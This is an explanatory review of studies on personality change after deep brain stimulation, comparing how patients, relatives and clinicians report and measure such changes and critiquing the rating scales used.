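# Conflicting reports of personality change after brain stimulation, and the same problem in AI models

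## Deep brain stimulation and the first reports of changed patients

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) uses implanted electrodes to deliver continuous, adjustable electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. Doctors offer it mainly to people with Parkinson's disease whose drugs no longer control their tremor, stiffness and slowness without serious side effects. It usually improves movement a great deal, but some patients and families also report a change of personality, and they do not always agree. A year after the operation, a wife may tell the neurologist that her husband has become short-tempered and careless with money, while the husband says that he has not changed, except that he can now walk. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, note that impulsivity and altered self-esteem after surgery are often more evident to caregivers than to patients.

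### How the treatment works

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes in the brain, usually one on each side, and connects them to a pulse generator, a device much like a heart pacemaker, under the skin below the collarbone. A clinician programs the generator from outside the body. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) lists the main settings as the amplitude, width (duration) and frequency of the pulses. Each electrode has several contacts along its length, so the clinician can move the stimulated zone up or down by choosing which contact is live. In one early French series, the average patient received pulses of 2.75 volts about 144 times a second, most of them 60 millionths of a second long. Older operations for Parkinson's disease destroyed tissue, whereas with DBS the team can change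 the settings, switch off the current or remove the system.

The usual target in Parkinson's disease is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. It belongs to a circuit that runs from the movement areas of the cortex through the basal ganglia (a group of deep nuclei) and back. Wilt and colleagues describe other circuits that run parallel to this one, including a cognitive loop for planning and the control of emotion, and two limbic loops for emotion and inhibition. All of them pass close together through the same deep structures. Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019) report in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* that the motor part of the nucleus lies towards the top, and the cognitive and limbic parts lie next to it, lower down. The surgeon aims for the motor part, but if the electrode sits slightly off or the current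 spreads, stimulation can reach the other parts and the patient may become elated, irritable or disinhibited. Kubu and colleagues, several of whom treat such patients, say the side effect disappears when the team changes the settings or repositions the electrode.

The motor benefit is large. According to *Triple perspective*, a 2025 article on assessing DBS outcomes, stimulating the subthalamic nucleus gives patients four to six fewer hours a day of "off" time, when a dose has worn off and symptoms return. It also reduces dyskinesias, the involuntary movements caused by long-term drug treatment, by about 60 percent.

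Doctors usually lower the dose of dopamine medication after surgery, often steeply, because stimulation partly replaces the drugs' effect. *Tackling psychosocial maladjustment in Parkinson's disease patients following subthalamic deep-brain stimulation* (Flores Alves Dos Santos, Tezenas du Montcel and colleagues, 2017) describes a Paris trial in which patients under usual care took a median of 1,247 milligrams a day before the operation. A year later, the median reduction was 557 milligrams. After surgery, a patient is therefore adjusting both to stimulation and to a lower dose of drugs that act on mood and motivation.

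### Before surgery is not before illness

Parkinson's disease kills the cells that supply dopamine, a chemical messenger that the brain needs for movement, drive and reward. Kubu and colleagues point out that the damage extends to regions that govern emotion, motivation, inhibition and judgement. They say James Parkinson, who first described the disease, was wrong to think that it left the senses and intellect uninjured. Wilt and colleagues collected estimates that 30 to 40 percent of patients have depression or anxiety, while estimates for apathy range from 17 to 70 percent. They also describe a personality profile in which patients tend to score low on impulsivity and novelty-seeking and high on industriousness and caution.

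The drugs can have the opposite effect. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and the dopamine agonists, which imitate it, lead some patients to gamble, overspend, binge on sweets or pursue sex compulsively. Some become addicted to the medication. *Subthalamic stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2012) treats these addictions as a possible reason to operate, since stimulation allows drastic cuts in the dose when other attempts to reduce it have failed. But lowering the dose can make patients apathetic.

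By the time of surgery, most patients have been ill for many years and have spent much of that time on drugs that alter behavior, so "before" can refer to more than one period. Suppose a cautious, withdrawn man becomes talkative and stubborn after the operation. His wife may report a change because she is comparing him with how he was shortly before surgery, while he may report a recovery because he is comparing himself with how he was at forty, before he became ill. Both reports may be accurate.

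### The French reports

In 2002, Houeto and colleagues, a French team, published one of the first direct studies of behaviour after subthalamic stimulation. They examined 24 of 28 consecutive patients, on average 19 months after implantation. The operations had succeeded by the usual standard, reducing motor disability by 69.5 percent and the daily drug dose by 60.5 percent. But when the patients were interviewed about work, family and social life, only nine showed good social adjustment, and the other 15 were moderately or severely impaired.

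The team measured personality with the Iowa Scales of Personality Change, on which a spouse or other relative rates the patient for 30 characteristics such as irritability, impatience and lack of initiative. The relative gave one rating for the present and another for the six months before surgery. On average the ratings had not changed, but eight patients had improved, seven had stayed about the same and eight had got worse. Ineichen and colleagues' review of assessment instruments, *Deep Brain Stimulation*, reports the same result as 35 percent improved and 35 percent worse.

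These figures come from informants who knew the patients well and who rated the "before" state from memory, in some cases after three years. The team set the cut-off between the groups at ten points on the total score after looking at how the scores were spread. Imprecise ratings alone would sort some patients into better and worse groups. Still, the average score of the eight patients in the worse group rose from 106 to 140, much more than the cut-off required.

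Houeto and colleagues read most of the psychiatric trouble as an amplification of disorders the patients already had, some of them previously unnoticed, and did not conclude that stimulation had given the patients new characters. Four of the five patients who were depressed after surgery had been depressed before. In another case, a 61-year-old man and his wife described his problems very differently. Stimulation had improved his movement by 86 percent, but he complained that something was missing and that he needed more energy, and he raised his own levodopa dose. His wife described aggression, mood swings, gambling and sexual exhibitionism. The doctors later discovered that he had concealed a period of alcohol misuse and an episode of hypomania, a state of abnormally raised mood and activity, from ten years before his Parkinson's disease began. They concluded that an old mood disorder had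 worsened.

Another patient, aged 57, stopped all his Parkinson's drugs once the stimulator was working. Four months later he had lost his initiative and no longer cared to see his friends. Three months on an antidepressant didn't help, but a dopamine agonist restored his interest within a month. His friends might well have seen this as a change of character. His recovery on the agonist suggests that he was short of dopamine.

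The same team soon obtained a different result in *Subthalamic stimulation in Parkinson disease* (2006), which followed 20 patients prospectively and assessed them before and after surgery. According to Ineichen and colleagues' summary, depression, anxiety and quality of life improved, while personality traits and social adjustment did not change. Adding assessments before surgery may explain part of the difference, but the source of the personality ratings had also changed. In the later study, patients rated themselves using the Temperament and Character Inventory, whereas the earlier study had relied on relatives.

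A third group of patients became the best known, and its results appeared twice in 2006 under nearly identical titles. Schüpbach and colleagues gave the fuller account in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006), subtitled "a distressed mind in a repaired body?" They assessed 29 patients before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later, using standard scales and long, unstructured interviews. Movement, daily activities and quality of life improved and cognition did not change significantly, but social adjustment did not improve. Marital conflicts occurred in 17 of 24 couples, and only nine of the 16 patients who had worked before surgery returned to work. Patients also described difficulties with their bodies and their sense of themselves, and ethicists later quoted these remarks as evidence about identity.

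Agid and colleagues drew the contrast more sharply in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease* (2006), whose subtitle asks whether "the doctor is happy, the patient less so". Both articles recommend that teams assess the patient's psychological and social situation before operating and monitor it afterwards. Schüpbach and colleagues wrote of helping patients and those around them cope with sudden changes in their lives after successful neurosurgery. On this view, the success is part of the difficulty. If a man no longer needs the care he has needed for ten years, for example, his wife, who has organised her life around providing it, loses her role. Houeto and colleagues had already offered that explanation for six deteriorating marriages in their series.

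The evidence for this reading is suggestive but thin. Schüpbach and colleagues did not compare these couples with couples who lived with Parkinson's disease over the same two years without surgery, so we cannot tell from the figure of 17 in 24 how much conflict the operation added. The lack of improvement in social adjustment also does not mean that it got worse.

Flores Alves Dos Santos and colleagues later tested the idea more directly. They cite social maladjustment in about a third of patients after stimulation and compare it to the "burden of normality", a term from epilepsy surgery for the difficulty some chronically ill people have in adjusting to being well. They randomly assigned 19 patients and their spouses to usual care, either alone or with seven two-hour sessions on what to expect from the operation and from each other, spread over the months before and after surgery. Seventeen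 patients completed the study. Two years after surgery, social adjustment had worsened in at least one area of life for eight of the ten patients who received usual care alone and one of the seven who had attended the sessions. The groups did not differ on the main outcome the team had chosen in advance, the state of the couple's relationship at one year, which had worsened for two patients in each group. The trial is too small to settle much, but if the difference in social adjustment holds up, some of the trouble has a source other than current in the wrong part of the nucleus, since the sessions did not change the electrode's position.

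Moutaud, in *DBS and the patient's lived experience*, describes a DBS team that took time to settle on an explanation for its socially maladjusted patients. The team first wrote about them in articles on the behavioural and cognitive problems that stimulation induces. Later it spoke of a "body-mind rupture" that called for psychological preparation. Some of these patients told the team that the stimulator was not working, or asked for more current. Moutaud interprets this as a wish for relief from more than their motor symptoms.

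Patients' own assessments still differ from the motor results. In the 2026 study *Age, emotional burden and deep brain stimulation electrode location*, motor symptoms fell by more than half on average, but self-rated quality of life improved by a clinically meaningful amount in 36.3 percent of patients and declined in 31.1 percent.

### Three people who report

Research on personality after DBS draws on three kinds of reporter. The first is the patient. Only the patient has direct access to what they feel and want, and can say whether a new enthusiasm feels like freedom or compulsion. But a patient in an elated state may see nothing wrong with it, and patients can also leave things out, as the 61-year-old did.

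A spouse or adult child sees the patient's spending, temper, and behavior when no doctor is present. Relatives have often known the patient for decades, so they can compare the patient's behavior now with how it was at different times in the past. But they are also involved in what they describe. When a wife says that her husband has become selfish, he may have developed a new trait, or he may just have stopped deferring to her now that he can dress himself.

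Clinicians rate patients from an interview or examination, after only a short acquaintance. Unlike families, they have seen many other patients and can change the stimulation settings and watch what happens. But they depend on what patients and families choose to tell them about life at home, and a good motor result can distract them from other changes. Houeto and colleagues admitted to a similar oversight in selecting candidates, when the severity of the Parkinson's disease led them to overlook histories of depression.

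Wilt and colleagues found that most research on personality after DBS relied on self-report alone, and that only a few studies asked caregivers or clinicians. When researchers do ask more than one person and the answers conflict, they have to decide what those answers show about the patient. If a patient says he is unchanged and his wife says he has changed, he may be unable to see the change, she may be describing a change in their marriage rather than in him, or the two may mean different things by "changed".

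## What patients, relatives and clinicians count as a personality change

When a wife says that her husband's personality has changed since his operation, she may mean that one of his traits has changed permanently, for example that he used to be patient and is now impatient. She may mean that he is in an abnormal mood or has developed a psychiatric symptom, such as compulsive spending. She may be pleased that he is again the man she knew before his illness. Or she may mean that he is no longer the same person. Psychologists mostly use the word "personality" for traits, but patients and families use it for all four, and researchers who interview them have often deliberately let them do so. These interviews bring up things that no questionnaire covers, but when a patient reports a change and his wife doesn't, they may be answering different questions.

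### A lasting shift in a trait

A trait is a relatively stable pattern of feeling, thinking and acting, so to show that one has changed, researchers need to know what the patient was like before treatment and wait long enough afterwards. Thomson (2020) tried to do both on a small scale, separately interviewing 11 people in the Melbourne region who were about to have DBS for Parkinson's disease and 11 caregivers. Nine of the caregivers were spouses, and all had known the patient for at least 29 years. The first interviews took place 3 to 25 days before surgery and the second about nine months after it. Two pairs dropped out, one because the patient decided against the operation, so the findings on change come from the remaining nine pairs.

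One patient chaired a community committee. Before surgery, the patient described sitting back, letting the other members decide and enjoying how well that worked. Nine months after surgery, the patient described going round the table, hearing everyone say no and then saying yes, and admitted with some embarrassment to having become careless and self-focused in the role. This is among the clearest cases of a changed trait in the interviews, because the patient gave the first account before surgery instead of recalling it afterwards. But nine months may be too short to show that the change is lasting. The patient may also have had more energy to run meetings after surgery, if fatigue had previously forced them to leave decisions to others.

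Of the nine patients, five had become more angry, frustrated or irritable, four happier, three more impulsive or impatient, three more withdrawn and two more assertive. A patient could show more than one of these changes. Patients and caregivers mostly described the same kinds of change. Thomson let them decide what counted as personality, so their answers also covered daily routine, self-confidence and how well the body worked.

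One caregiver first said that DBS had not changed the patient's personality, then said he had become a little more assertive, then added that "assertive" was not quite the right word, and finally said that one might call it a slight personality change. The patient had always been passive, and the caregiver found it funny to hear him disagree with people. The caregiver described the same behaviour throughout and was unsure only whether so small a difference counted as a personality change.

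### A mood or a psychiatric symptom

Some of what families call a personality change looks to a doctor like an episode of illness. Another caregiver in Thomson's study described a man who talked without stopping, jumped from topic to topic and rang people up to say he would collect them in ten minutes. The episode ended when the neurologist changed the stimulation settings. Caregivers found such episodes frightening, and one wondered whether the future would be like this. Families were relieved when an episode ended, but patients were not always. According to his caregiver, one man compared the end of his episode to coming off a medication, because he had felt great.

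If personality means traits, a state that appears at one stimulation setting and disappears at another is not a personality change. But the people living with it cannot tell it from a lasting change while it is happening, because they do not know that it will end.

Mosley and colleagues (2019) studied much more severe episodes. They interviewed ten patients with Parkinson's disease and, separately, their spouses, 6 to 12 months after surgery. They chose these couples because the patients had developed psychiatric symptoms, so the interviews show what such symptoms mean to a family but provide little evidence of how common they are. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen note in *Deflating the deep brain stimulation causes personality changes bubble* (2020) that three of the ten patients had no psychiatric history. The interviewer was also the psychiatrist who had assessed the patients before and after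 surgery, and he believed that stimulation had caused their behaviour.

*Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues, 2023), a review of nine interview studies with 117 caregivers, quotes a woman whose husband became irritable and drank heavily after his stimulation was increased. He assaulted her and attempted suicide. She said she would have acted sooner if the doctors had warned her of "a change of personality". The clinical team had covered psychiatric side effects in an hour-long session before surgery. Some of the families did not take the warning in, or did not think it applied to them, but the vocabulary may also have been part of the difficulty. When a clinician warns of hypomania and a wife notices that her husband has become a different sort of man, they may not realise that they are talking about the same thing.

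Researchers sometimes group personality with mood and behaviour. In *Researcher Views on Changes in Personality, Mood, and Behavior*, Zuk, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 people who were developing newer stimulation systems. Most knew of changes in personality, mood or behaviour. An answer to a question about all three does not distinguish a change in a trait from a few weeks of elation.

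### The return of a hidden self

Several of Thomson's patients said after surgery that they had their "old self" back, and their caregivers agreed. One caregiver said his wife, who used to worry a great deal, was laughing at his corny jokes again. Another patient, whose device surgeons had removed because of an infection, said that with stimulation "it was the old me". Only patients who had benefited from the operation talked this way.

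Nobody minded the change in these cases, but the idea of a restored self is harder to apply when the self that returns is a difficult one. One man in the study by Mosley and colleagues, a retired senior administrator, became coarse and irritable a month after surgery, took up sports betting and bought a sports car in an internet auction. He, his wife and the psychiatrist largely agreed about what he had done but interpreted it differently. The psychiatrist regarded the behaviour as a side effect, and it eased when the team moved the stimulation. The man regarded his urges as an expression of his own free will. He believed he was thinking about them more because his brain was more active, and he did not want the stimulation reduced. His wife's view fell between the two. She recognised the man he had been in his early twenties, but exaggerated and unwilling to compromise.

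Gilbert and colleagues report that other participants, like his wife, saw a younger, livelier and more outgoing "real" self that Parkinson's disease had taken away and DBS had allowed to re-emerge.

*Becoming more oneself?* (De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 18 patients in Amsterdam who were receiving DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an illness of intrusive thoughts and repeated acts, such as washing or checking, that can take up nearly all of a person's waking time. Their electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, which is not the usual target in Parkinson's disease, and had been there for 6 to 91 months. The interviewers asked the patients whether they felt, thought or acted differently and whether they had "changed as a person", and let them explain what they meant. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four that they had not changed, and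 one that she had become less herself. For anyone who fell ill as a child, becoming more oneself cannot mean returning to an earlier adult self. The team sought as varied a group as possible, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who expressed themselves well, so 13 out of 18 is not an estimate of how often patients feel more themselves after DBS.

Twelve of the 18 patients had already wondered how to tell a side effect from their own character. Most often they compared themselves with how they had been before the OCD began, which for some meant primary school. Some relied on relatives who had known them as children. Adrian (a pseudonym), who had been ill since the age of 13, noticed that he now did things his father used to do and took this as a sign that the behaviour was in his genes. One woman judged by whether she felt good about the new behaviour.

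That last test is a poor one, because patients can dislike a change and still regard it as their own. "Janet" had lost friends since the operation because she spoke her mind, and she was less interested in other people, which bothered her. She doubted at first whether this was still her, but when the interviewer pressed her, she said she thought she was more like the person she was now, and that the OCD had made her adjust too much to others. Patients can also recover an old self without being satisfied with it. For *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023), Thomson, Segrave and colleagues interviewed six patients and five caregivers before surgery and nine months after it. The patients who had benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before the depression, but still far from the person they wanted to be.

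### A break in identity

"He is a different person" can mean that one person has replaced another, or that the same person is now more open, blunt or impulsive. De Haan and colleagues found that their patients almost always meant the second. One patient, Adrian, called his self before the operation Adrian-1 and his self after it Adrian-2, and his taste in music had changed from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. Even he thought he was becoming the "natural" Adrian. In Thomson's study, patients and caregivers talked easily about personality changes but gave short, hesitant answers when asked whether the patient still felt like himself or herself. Most said yes, including people who had just listed how they had changed.

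The one woman with OCD who felt less herself overall came closest to describing a break in identity. Stimulation had raised her libido so much that it seemed to her "as if there was someone standing next to me" who had these desires. New settings corrected this, and she said she was herself again. But she was left with a short temper and could no longer do several things at once. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 confirmed that this had not been like her. She complained that something foreign had entered her life. She still spoke of the years before surgery as her own, so even this case does not amount to one person replacing another.

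None of the patients or spouses in the study by Mosley and colleagues thought that DBS had changed the patient's identity, though some felt that it had overridden his autonomy, his ability to govern what he did. Gilbert and colleagues report that Snoek and colleagues objected to the habit of treating personality, identity, agency, autonomy, authenticity and self as one item without defining any of them. If patients can lose control of their actions and keep their identity, a single yes or no for all six concepts hides the difference.

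Spouses sometimes say "not the man I married", which ethicists could easily take for a statement about identity. Adrian's wife said it about his behaviour after DBS. A caregiver in Thomson's study used almost the same words before the operation, about compulsive behaviour that had developed with Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it. Cavallieri and colleagues later listed the caregiver's remark among accounts of rebuilding life after stimulation, so a reader of their review would naturally assume that stimulation had caused the change.

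Philosophers have proposed stricter accounts of when a person has changed, and de Haan and colleagues compare several. Synofzik and Schlaepfer count even movement and sensation as parts of personality, so a patient whose tremor stops has already changed. Witt and colleagues think a person changes only when her core attitudes do, meaning those that change many other attitudes when they change. By that standard, the patient on the committee probably did not change. Schechtman holds that people form their identities by living their lives as stories, and that DBS threatens identity when it disrupts the story. Baylis thinks that identity is always changing through dealings with others, and that DBS threatens it only when a patient can no longer contribute meaningfully to her own life story.

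De Haan and colleagues find none of these accounts much use in a clinic. If everything counts as personality, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and Witt and colleagues give no test for which attitudes are core. A more practical objection to the accounts based on stories is that a patient and his wife can fit almost any change into a plausible story, including one that the doctor should have removed by adjusting the stimulator.

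### What clinicians can notice

In 2019, Thomson, Segrave and Carter asked 16 Australian clinicians about personality changes after DBS. Some of the clinicians used it for movement disorders and others for psychiatric conditions. According to Gilbert and colleagues' summary, those who treated movement disorders saw personality changes, but most were temporary, occurred in the first three months and could usually be managed. These clinicians described irritability, impulsiveness and poor decisions, and disagreed about how often these occurred. Some attributed most of the changes to the stimulation itself, because they tended to follow an adjustment of the stimulator. But most clinicians named several causes, including changes of medication, the progress of the disease and the upheaval of treatment in a patient's life.

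Clinicians who treated psychiatric conditions described no changes in personality, although many patients with OCD reported large ones. The clinicians most likely classified these changes as something else, since in depression they described patients' earlier personality returning as the illness lifted. De Haan and colleagues point out that psychiatric patients have DBS in order to feel, think and behave differently. A psychiatrist who sees a withdrawn patient become talkative records a recovery, while a neurologist treating a tremor may record the same change as a side effect.

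Neurologists often know their patients' characters from before the operation, which helps them notice a change, but they spend little time with them. One caregiver in Thomson's study said that the neurologist had not asked about behaviour because sorting out the medication and the machine took up most of the appointment. Another said that the neurologist would never have known about the patient's impulsive behaviour if she had not come along and mentioned it, because the patient would have just said "I'm fine". Patients who lived far from the city had fewer consultations, and caregivers with full-time jobs could not always come. Thomson reports that clinicians also said some patients would sooner tell a nurse than a specialist about gambling or other compulsions.

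Short visits probably also make mild, gradual changes harder for clinicians to notice than sudden ones. Clinicians can easily spot a sudden change in the weeks after an adjustment and can test it by adjusting again. A few of Thomson's patients believed that stimulation had made them irritable or assertive but had done nothing about it, because they could live with it or thought moving better was worth it. One caregiver had the impression that clinicians attributed such changes to Parkinson's disease and moved on, unless the problem was big or they could change it. So the clinicians are probably right that most of the changes they see and treat soon pass, but they may never hear about milder changes that last.

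### Which disagreements are only about words

Some disagreements about personality change are merely verbal, and disappear when both sides stop using the word "personality" and describe what the patient now does, feels and values. De Haan and colleagues noticed that one patient would answer "yes, totally" and another "no, not at all" and mean the same thing, because they differed on whether becoming one's real self counts as a change. They suggest that people who say yes are thinking of how they act towards others, and people who say no are thinking of their convictions and outlook. Most of their patients acted differently but kept their convictions. This explains how "Peter" could say both that he had not changed and that he had to get used to himself. His opinions were the same, but he was now accepting invitations after decades of making excuses.

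For the same reason, de Haan and colleagues doubt the yes-or-no question used by Lewis and colleagues, who did not define the term and apparently followed up only the people who said yes. Patients who had changed a great deal by becoming more themselves could have answered no. The psychiatric clinicians who reported "no change" and their patients who felt "more myself" may likewise have been describing the same recovery.

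Other conflicts would remain even if everyone agreed on what "personality" means. The man who would have told his neurologist that he was fine and the caregiver who corrected him disagreed about what had been happening at home, or about whether to mention it.

Couples can also agree on the behaviour and disagree about its cause. One of Thomson's patients and his caregiver both said that he lost his temper more than he used to. He blamed DBS, because the change was abrupt and his Parkinson's disease had always progressed slowly. She thought the illness might be responsible, because she knew another placid man with the disease who had become exasperated in the same way. Their disagreement was factual, and each had a reason that the other could weigh. When pairs disagreed in this way, patients suspected the stimulation more often than caregivers did.

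Adrian and his wife disagree about something harder to check. He believes he is becoming the man he would have been without OCD, while she compares him with the man she married. Defining a personality change as a departure from the patient's true self would not settle their disagreement, because nobody knew Adrian as an adult without OCD before his operation.

Some couples want different things. In the French study by Schüpbach and colleagues, quoted by Cavallieri and colleagues, a wife said that she and her husband had been a perfect couple while he was ill. Now he wanted to go out and meet new people, and she preferred him as he was before, "always nice and docile". She could be unhappy about the change even if she accepted that he had recovered and that this was his old character.

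The choice of word also affects treatment. If the doctor calls the new behaviour a side effect, the remedy is to change the settings. If the doctor calls it a recovery, the couple may get counselling, or nothing. De Haan and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to ask whether the patient feels that the changes fit, and whether the patient and the family disagree about them, rather than try to settle the definition. In Adrian's case the answer to both was yes. He enjoyed parties and dinners for the first time in decades, but his wife was embarrassed by the way he talked to strangers and by his failure to notice when he annoyed people. The team tried other settings, but the compulsions came back at once.

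## How personality change is measured

De Haan and colleagues needed long interviews to find out that Adrian and his wife were comparing him with how he had been at different times in the past. To study many patients, researchers use questionnaires and rating scales, so that everyone answers the same questions and the answers can be scored. They must first decide which characteristics to include, who should rate them, and which earlier period the rater should compare with the present. DBS studies differ on all three points, and most of their instruments come from research on healthy people or people with brain damage.

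Kubu and colleagues sort the measures that neurology clinics use into those for ordinary traits, those for personality disorders, and those for the behaviour typical of frontal lobe damage. These measures have been shown to give similar results on repetition (reliability) and to measure what they are supposed to (validity). But a questionnaire that is valid for healthy adults or stroke patients may not be valid for someone whose movement, drugs and brain stimulation have all changed within a few months. Ineichen and colleagues argue that DBS research lacks valid instruments for subtler changes. They cite a study in which patients and caregivers, when interviewed, described changes that the standard scales did not adequately reflect.

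### Questionnaires about ordinary traits

Most psychologists describe personality by the "Big Five" traits, which are neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and unstable emotions), extraversion, openness to new ideas and experiences, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The NEO inventories measure each trait and six narrower facets of it. In the current version, the NEO-PI-3, people rate 240 statements about daily life from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). *The association between lifelong personality and clinical phenotype in the FTD-ALS spectrum*, a study of patients with degenerative brain diseases, reports that this takes 30 to 40 minutes. Relatives can fill in an observer version, which they used in *Interaction between personality traits and cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease pathology* to describe from memory what a person had been like before the illness.

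The NEO inventories have no cut-off between normal and abnormal, so a researcher can report that a patient's neuroticism has risen but not whether the rise is a problem. *Iowa Scales of Personality Change* (Barrash, 2024), the manual for a rival instrument, adds that questionnaires for healthy people may miss the changes that follow brain damage. One team that used a short NEO form found no personality change after head injury and suspected that the form had missed it, but the patients may not have changed.

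The Big Five Inventory covers the same traits with only 44 items, eight of them for neuroticism. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) changed the response options so that patients and relatives marked whether each characteristic had increased, decreased or stayed the same since treatment began. The team scored these answers +1, −1 and 0 and counted a trait as increased if its total was above zero. So if a wife marked one neuroticism item as increased and the other seven as unchanged, her husband counted as more neurotic. A threshold this low will make change look common. Scharfenort and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability and validity of this version still need to be assessed.

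Wilt and colleagues were surprised to find that DBS researchers had used the Big Five less often than questionnaires based on the psychiatrist Robert Cloninger's theory. The main one is the Temperament and Character Inventory, which patients fill in about themselves. It measures four dimensions of temperament (novelty seeking, harm avoidance, reward dependence and persistence) and three of character (self-directedness, cooperativeness and self-transcendence). Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) describe what each dimension covers in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*. Novelty seeking, for example, combines curiosity, impulsiveness, extravagance and disorderliness.

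Some personality scales combine traits in ways that make scores hard to interpret in Parkinson's disease. Harm avoidance, for example, covers worry, fear of uncertainty, shyness and how easily a person tires. A patient who has more energy after surgery could therefore score lower on harm avoidance without becoming bolder.

The questionnaire's length is another difficulty. Pham and colleagues gave a 125-item version to 40 patients and had to exclude nine from the comparison because they had left more than a fifth of the answers blank at one session or the other. If apathetic or restless patients are the least likely to finish, these exclusions remove some of the patients most important to the study.

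The Big Five also has no separate trait for honesty, although Ineichen and colleagues list lying among the behaviours that clinicians have described after DBS. A newer model of personality, HEXACO, adds honesty and humility as a sixth trait.

### Impulsiveness, rated by patients and relatives

Because stimulation can make patients rash, some researchers measure impulsiveness separately. The UPPS scale, named for Urgency, Premeditation, Perseverance and Sensation Seeking, has 45 statements, each scored from 1 to 4 by how well it describes the person. Someone who scores high on Lack of Premeditation tends to act without thinking about the consequences, and someone who scores high on Lack of Perseverance has trouble staying with a boring or difficult task.

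Pham and colleagues gave patients one form and close relatives another, before surgery and three months after. They expected that some patients might be less aware of their own changes. Because the team added the UPPS partway through the study, only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed it both times.

The urgency items cover rash acts in a bad mood. A patient elated by stimulation is more likely to act rashly in a good mood, so the scale may underrate his rashness unless the premeditation items capture it. Three months is also early to rate personality. Barrash recommends waiting at least four months after a brain condition begins, because early behaviour may not last and the family may not yet have seen the patient in enough situations. The same caution seems sensible after brain surgery.

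Pham and colleagues also checked whether patients were presenting themselves too favourably. They used two yes-or-no scales from the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, the 21-item Lie scale and the 23-item neuroticism scale. Researchers suspect faking when people who score high on the Lie scale report very little neuroticism, but the team did not find this pattern. The check works only for a group, and it cannot detect a patient who sincerely believes that nothing has changed.

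### Scales built for brain damage

People with frontal lobe damage can become listless, tactless or unable to plan. The Frontal Lobe Personality Scale, later renamed the Frontal Systems Behavior Scale (FrSBe), has 46 items on these three problems, labelled apathy, disinhibition and executive dysfunction. It has one form for the patient and one for the family.

Levy, Zurawel and colleagues used the older version with patients in Tel Aviv for *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* (2023). They assessed the patients about three months before surgery and again about 16 months after it, and reported the families' scores under the heading of personality changes. Much of what the scale records could have other explanations. Barrash notes that people can be apathetic because they are depressed, because damage has reduced their drive,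 or because they cannot plan an activity. After DBS, a cut in dopamine medication could also cause apathy, and the apathy score would be the same whatever the cause. Ineichen and colleagues add that raters' expectations of DBS can influence their answers.

The Iowa Scales of Personality Change, which Houeto and colleagues used in 2002, are more detailed. A relative gives each of the 30 characteristics a "Before" and a "Now" score from 1 to 7, with descriptions as a guide. This takes about 75 minutes. Patients do not rate themselves, because people with brain injuries often underestimate their problems.

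*Iowa Scales of Personality Change* (Barrash, 1997), a form that relatives fill in, describes the behavior that fits particular scores, so that two relatives are more likely to mean the same thing by the same number. A man scores 3 for irritability if he is irritable now and then, for reasons that would annoy most people, and soon calms down. He scores 5 if he is often more irritated than others would be when things go against him, and may shout, curse or storm out. He scores 7 if small things annoy him so easily that he is irritable nearly all the time. For impulsivity, one sign of a 5 is that he buys things he sees in a shop even though he can't afford them and doesn't really need them.

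The form does not suit DBS well, however, because it defines "Before" as the years before the neurological condition began, which for a patient with Parkinson's disease may be a decade or more before surgery. A wife who follows the instructions therefore rates the combined effect of the disease, the drugs and the stimulation. Houeto and colleagues avoided this by asking relatives about the six months before the operation. Relatives are also instructed to rate the patient as he is now, "regardless of why he is that way", so the scores are not evidence of what caused any change.

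Four of the 30 characteristics are meant to detect biased raters: vanity, manipulativeness, frugality and "Type A" behaviour (being driven and competitive). Barrash does not expect these to increase after brain damage, so if a wife reports that several have risen by more than one point, the clinician should suspect that she is exaggerating. This inference is less reliable after DBS. If stimulation has made a man elated and overactive, he might really have become more driven, and his wife's accurate report would then be treated as evidence of exaggeration.

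### Why scales for pathology miss improvement

The Iowa scores run from 1 to 7, with 3 as average. Scores of 4 to 7 indicate increasing disturbance, and only 1 and 2 are better than average. Barrash chose this design because raters tend to give scores close to the average, and the extra points for disturbance encourage them to distinguish moderate from severe problems. A patient who starts at 3 can therefore get worse by four points but better by only two.

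The scoring sheet from the University of Iowa (1997) is skewed further in the same direction. It defines an "acquired personality disturbance" as a score that has risen by at least two points and is now 4 or higher. A man whose irritability rises from 3 to 5 meets this definition, but he would not if it fell from 6 to 3, even if his wife thinks that is the greatest change in years.

A researcher can still find that improvement by subtracting one score from the other, as Houeto and colleagues did. But this works only for patients who had a problem to begin with, and for the characteristics on the form. The Iowa Scales do not cover generosity, humour or confidence, so if a patient becomes funnier after surgery, his wife can report it only in the comments.

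A scale that measures only symptoms can make a mixed result look bad when scores are averaged across a group. Suppose ten patients become livelier after surgery and ten become tactless, and none of the 20 had any symptoms beforehand. On a disinhibition scale, the ten tactless patients raise the average, but the ten livelier ones cannot lower it because they already had the best possible score. The study then reports that patients became more disinhibited, which is true of half of them, and does not record the others' improvement.

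### Interviews by clinicians

The Ardouin Scale of Behavior was made for Parkinson's disease. A trained psychologist interviews the patient using a set list of topics, with freedom to ask further questions, and rates 21 items from 0 (no change) to 4 (severe change). The items include effects of too little dopamine, such as apathy, anxiety and depression, and effects of too much, such as compulsive shopping, gambling, hypersexuality, risk-taking and being active at night. Because the psychologist can ask what a patient bought or how late they stayed up, the interview can distinguish a new hobby from a compulsion better than a questionnaire can.

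The number of patients counted as having a problem depends on where researchers set the cut-off. *Imbalanced motivated behaviors according to motor sign asymmetry in drug-naïve Parkinson's disease* studied patients who had not yet taken any medication. It counted a score of 2 as a problem for apathy, anxiety and depression, but a score of 1 was enough for the behaviours linked to excess dopamine.

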